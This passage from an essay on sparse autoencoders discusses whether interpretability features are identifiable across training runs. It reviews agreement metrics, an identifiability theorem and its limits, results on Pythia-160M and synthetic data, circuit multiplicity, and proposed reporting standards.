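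Training runs disagree in ways that reordering, flipping or rescaling features can't explain, because these changes never affect how many features two inputs share. For a text about dogs and a text about another animal, a dictionary with directions for "animal" and "dog" gives one shared feature, while a dictionary with a merged direction for dogs gives none. The orphan features that Paulo and Belrose found, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, differ from their partners in this way too.

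### Choosing what counts as relabelling

This argument assumes that which inputs share a feature is a real fact and that the order of the features is not. An opponent can say that this assumption already contains the realist's conclusion. Ismael and van Fraassen concede the general point about physics, writing, "Logic alone will not decide what is physically superfluous in a model." Their example of a superfluous quantity, taken from the philosopher Clark Glymour, gives the opponent quite a strong case. A revised version of Newton's theory replaces force with the sum of two quantities, "morce" and "gorce". Only the sum has any effect, so adding to one what we subtract from the other changes nothing observable. Later layers of a network likewise receive only the whole activation. On this view, a dictionary's division of the activation into contributions is as superfluous as the division of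 force into morce and gorce.

The realist can reply that no law constrains morce or gorce separately, whereas the sparse model does constrain the separate contributions. If at most $k$ of them can be non-zero, most ways of redistributing an activation among the features violate that limit. Ismael and van Fraassen count anything the laws constrain as physically significant, so the contributions would qualify. But this reply works only if sparsity is a law of the network. If sparsity is merely the analyst's preference for short descriptions, the split is as superfluous as the opponent claims. The realist therefore needs evidence for the sparse model itself, such as successful predictions about new inputs or about the effects of changing the weights.

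Bradley and Weatherall reach a similar conclusion about the gloves. The reduced theory can't express whether a world with a single glove contains a left or a right one, so anyone who thinks there must be a fact about that will find the theory incomplete. They also point out that the reduced theory has a symmetry of its own, since "glove A matches glove B" can always be rewritten as "glove B matches glove A", and nobody wants to remove this symmetry. Whether a symmetry is a problem depends on what we want the theory to express. Read and Møller-Nielsen raise a related worry in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*. They think that if we define symmetries partly by what we can observe, symmetry becomes redundant as a guide to what exists.

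The same choice arises for features that push in opposite directions. Suppose praise adds $2d$ to an activation and complaints add $-2d$. A signed code has one sentiment feature, with coefficients 2 and $-2$. A non-negative code needs two features, one along $d$ and one along $-d$. The contributions are identical under both codes, so they cannot settle how many features there are. The number depends on whether we define a feature as a whole line or half of one.

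The choice of which transformations to treat as relabelling can still be reasonable if it follows from the question an analyst wants to answer. An analyst who only wants to know whether a layer contains information about professions can treat every invertible linear map as relabelling, because a linear classifier can do equally well after any of them. This doesn't work for checking whether two passages activate the same feature, because a general linear map mixes the features.

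## Should interpretability methods come with identifiability guarantees?

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations from few features, which doesn't require them to find the same features in every run. Paulo and Belrose showed that two runs often learn different ones. Some researchers now argue that interpretability methods should have to be reproducible. They want papers to measure agreement between runs, and they want theorems that give the conditions under which runs must agree.

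### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. If every run gives different features, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular feature, and someone has to label each new dictionary from scratch. Agreement matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the feature descriptions, because outsiders can't check the descriptions against the data.

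Song and colleagues compare two dictionaries by pairing their features one to one and averaging the absolute cosines of the pairs. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same up to order, sign and scale. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features scored 0.80 on Pythia-160M after they tuned the settings for the highest agreement. The rarest features averaged 0.51 and the most common ones 0.96.

They propose this score as a stand-in for agreement with the true sources, which nobody can measure in a real model. In simulations the two usually rose and fell together, and agreement between runs was lower. For example, SAEs with twice as many features as sources scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against each other, because different runs filled the spare features differently. But in the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, standard SAEs agreed more with each other (average cosine 0.57)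 than with the true directions (0.48). High agreement between runs therefore doesn't guarantee equally good recovery of the true sources.

### A theorem for sparse autoencoders

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the mechanism a network uses. They argue that if two SAEs trained on the same activations suggest different mechanisms, they can't both be correct.

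Two SAEs can share a dictionary and still give an input different codes, so comparing dictionaries is not enough. Suppose $k = 2$ and the dictionary contains unit vectors along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The point $(3,3)$ is 3 times the first vector plus 3 times the second, and also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. Two SAEs with this dictionary could both reconstruct the point exactly with no active features in common.

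Their Theorem 3.2 extends the example to all $k \geq 2$. The dictionary in the proof is extreme because all its columns lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 40$, it could reconstruct only activations in a 40-dimensional subspace of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space. The theorem therefore does not show that trained dictionaries have this fault.

Restricted isometry would rule out the fault, but nobody can check it for every possible support. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, *approximate restricted isometry*. For any two inputs in the data, it requires the isometry inequality to hold only for combinations of the features active on at least one of them.

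They estimate it by summing each feature's squared cosines with the others in such a set, then averaging over the set. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.10. A plain TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and adding the measure to the training loss as a penalty lowered this to 0.11. The theorem allows no bad combinations, but this average can miss a single one.

Their main result, Theorem 3.6, compares two SAEs trained on the same data. Their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to a signed permutation, if:

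1. Both SAEs satisfy approximate restricted isometry.
2. For every feature, some pair of inputs has that feature and no other in common, and no two features always occur together.
3. The coefficients on each support vary enough to fill a $k$-dimensional volume.
4. The activations have bounded length, and the reconstruction error stays below a fixed limit on every input.

The proof intersects subspaces, like the earlier uniqueness proofs for sparse codes. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

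By the paper's formula, the theorem's limit on the error is at most about $1/(24\sqrt{k})$ of the length of the longest activation, or 0.7% for $k = 40$. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.148 on activations of length one, so its typical error is about 38%. Even their best SAE on synthetic data has an error of about 3%. The theorem therefore covers none of the SAEs in the paper. It indicates which properties should help, but the evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

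After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated its proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the third condition was too weak. It guaranteed varied coefficients among inputs that share a support in one SAE, but the proof required this variety among inputs that share a support in both. They strengthened the condition and fixed the proof. Lean has checked the main argument but not the step that derives the required variety from the new condition.

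### Perfect agreement on synthetic data, but not on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. The first lets coefficients be negative and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value, so one feature can represent both ends of an axis. The second adds the isometry penalty, which gives iSAE. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times, which gives iSAE-ME.

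The experiment used several copies of each design, trained from different random seeds. Each synthetic data point combined 40 of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. In the table, the overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The code difference is relative to the average length of a code.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active features | Code difference | Dictionary cosine |
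|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.606 |
| Synthetic | Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.935 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.933 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
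| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data, the full design gives almost perfectly consistent results. The baseline scores poorly partly because the synthetic coefficients can be negative, and a plain TopK SAE needs two features to represent each such source. But from signed TopK to iSAE-ME, the overlap doubles while the dictionary cosine barely changes, which is good evidence that the one-step encoder was limiting the quality of the codes.

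On Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME again rebuilds activations best, but two of its runs share about 22 of the 40 active features per token (an overlap of 0.375), compared with about 23 for the plain baseline. However, its code difference is smaller than the baseline's. Signed TopK agrees best, with about 31 shared features. Adding the isometry penalty lowered that overlap but raised it when matching pursuit computed the codes from the learned dictionary.

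Nelson and colleagues suspect that training stops at different solutions. Pythia's activations may also have no exact sparse code, in which case a more flexible encoder could reach a larger number of nearly equally good solutions. Their results don't distinguish these explanations.

The more stable SAEs were no more useful on SAEBench. All four designs picked out labelled concepts with an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909. Plain TopK did best at removing a misleading signal from a classifier.

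### Other ways to make runs agree

Wang and colleagues fix the order of the features by training the SAE to reconstruct activations from its first feature alone, then the first two, and so on. They state a theorem that this objective recovers the true features in order of frequency if the dictionary's spark is large enough.

The theorem as stated can't hold in general. Suppose two sources point 30 degrees apart and each input contains exactly one of them at strength 1, the first source on 60% of inputs and the second on 40%. With the true dictionary, the first feature alone leaves an average squared error of 0.4, and both together leave none. A single direction halfway between the sources leaves a squared error of 0.067 on every input. If the objective weights both reconstructions equally, its value is 0.2 for the true dictionary and 0.067 for the merged direction, so the true dictionary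 doesn't minimize it.

On Gemma 2 2B, the order of features was more consistent across ordered SAEs than across nested dictionaries with a few large groups, but the ordered SAEs' average cosine was lower. Only the first thousand or so of their 4,096 features were more stable. Consistent order also matters little, since the order is only a convention.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) add a penalty on large weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that reappeared across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed roughly 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k = 40$. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty mostly finds a better dictionary size, but they did not test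 this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

They also report that steering the model with a feature succeeded 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These rates exclude features for which they couldn't generate a valid description. There were 115 such features among the 300 sampled with the penalty and none among the 300 sampled without it. Counting them as failures lowers the rate with the penalty to 8%.

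Choosing a smaller $k$ can also raise agreement. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too small a $k$ makes an SAE mix correlated concepts, so the most reproducible setting may give the wrong features.

### Many explanations for one small network

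An explanation also includes parts built on features, and these may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of a network's units and connections that still compute the same function when the rest is removed, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign logic gates to the units that were consistent with the units' activations, and found 536 on average.

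They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a candidate, they replaced those units' activations with the activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but did not make the explanation unique.

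*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler example. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone, so preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them. Intervening on single units shows that the complete explanation includes both. If we set B to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only A still outputs 0.

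This example weakens the claim that two different mechanisms cannot both be right. Each small circuit correctly describes a pathway that is enough to produce the output, and is wrong only as a description of the whole network. Two SAE features from different runs might also be partial descriptions, depending on what the analyst claims about them.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits with different structures that do the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the differences there may be harmless. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different reasonable analysis choices produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

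### Arguments against requiring guarantees

An identifiability guarantee can hold even when the learned features don't match the true ones. Suppose all the texts are about animals and some are about dogs, and that on the dog texts the "animal" and "dog" sources always have equal strength, which varies from text to text. An SAE with two features and $k = 1$ can reconstruct every text exactly with one feature for "animal" and one merged feature for "animal plus dog". This dictionary meets all the conditions of Theorem 3.6, so every other SAE that meets them must learn the same merged feature, even if the network represents the two concepts separately. The theorem's conditions concern the learned features, not the sources, and Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim to recover the truth. But a reader who sees "identifiable" in a paper's title could easily assume that the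 paper does claim this.

Requiring a guarantee could also encourage researchers to choose assumptions just because they give a unique answer, as Koopmans and Reiersøl warned economists in 1950. Any method becomes reproducible if everyone uses the same random seed, but that doesn't make its answer more likely to be right. A strong penalty or a very small dictionary can have a similar effect that is harder to notice.

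Agreement can also arise when there are no discrete sources, as on the quarter-circle, but Theorem 3.6 does not certify that example. With two directions, the largest error is 38% of the radius, and the theorem allows at most 0.8%. Adding a third direction lowers the error to 26%, but it also puts neighbouring directions closer together, which lowers the limit to under 0.3%. Requiring the theorem's conditions to hold would therefore keep an analyst from mistaking these directions for discrete sources, whereas counting reproducible features would not.

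Finally, some uses, such as detecting a labelled concept, don't need uniqueness. Patil and colleagues found an average matched cosine of about 0.35 across seeds for SAEs on physics networks, and they call the different dictionaries equally valid decompositions of the same space. Song and colleagues accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a defined and measured level of stability. They add that even a set of features chosen for usefulness is more useful if it stays the same across runs.

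I think this reply justifies requiring researchers to measure agreement, but not requiring a theorem. No current theorem covers an SAE trained on a real language model, so a strict requirement would exclude every SAE in use or push researchers towards theorems whose conditions they can't meet. Researchers can already measure agreement, and low agreement is informative even if high agreement proves little.

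### What a report could state

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Many instead supported these claims with good scores on tests, such as the effect of removing a component. They chose the ten papers deliberately, and a second audit of 30 papers found the same overall pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. They propose that authors state whether a claim is causal, explain what would identify the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and describe how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

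For a learned dictionary, a report along these lines could include:

1. The assumptions, including the dictionary size, the value of $k$ and how the authors chose them. If they chose the settings that maximised agreement, readers need to know.
2. The ambiguity class. For features that reappear in nearly every run, this could be a signed permutation. For the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the most an analyst could claim is the region that the features fill together.
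3. Tests that the dictionary could have failed, such as whether the coefficients of features that occur together vary freely, and how the reconstruction error compares with the limit in any theorem the authors cite.
4. Agreement across random seeds, for the codes as well as the directions, next to the number of live features and the reconstruction error. Readers could then see whether a penalty bought the agreement by shrinking the dictionary.
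5. Agreement across data. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained SAEs on activations from two general text collections, the Pile and Dolma, to see whether the same features came back.

The fourth item at least doubles the compute needed for training. That is practical for small models, since Nelson and colleagues needed about four hours to train a plain TopK SAE on Pythia-160M. For larger models, an analyst might have to predict stability from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from one run separated stable from unstable features with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activation frequency alone gave 0.61.
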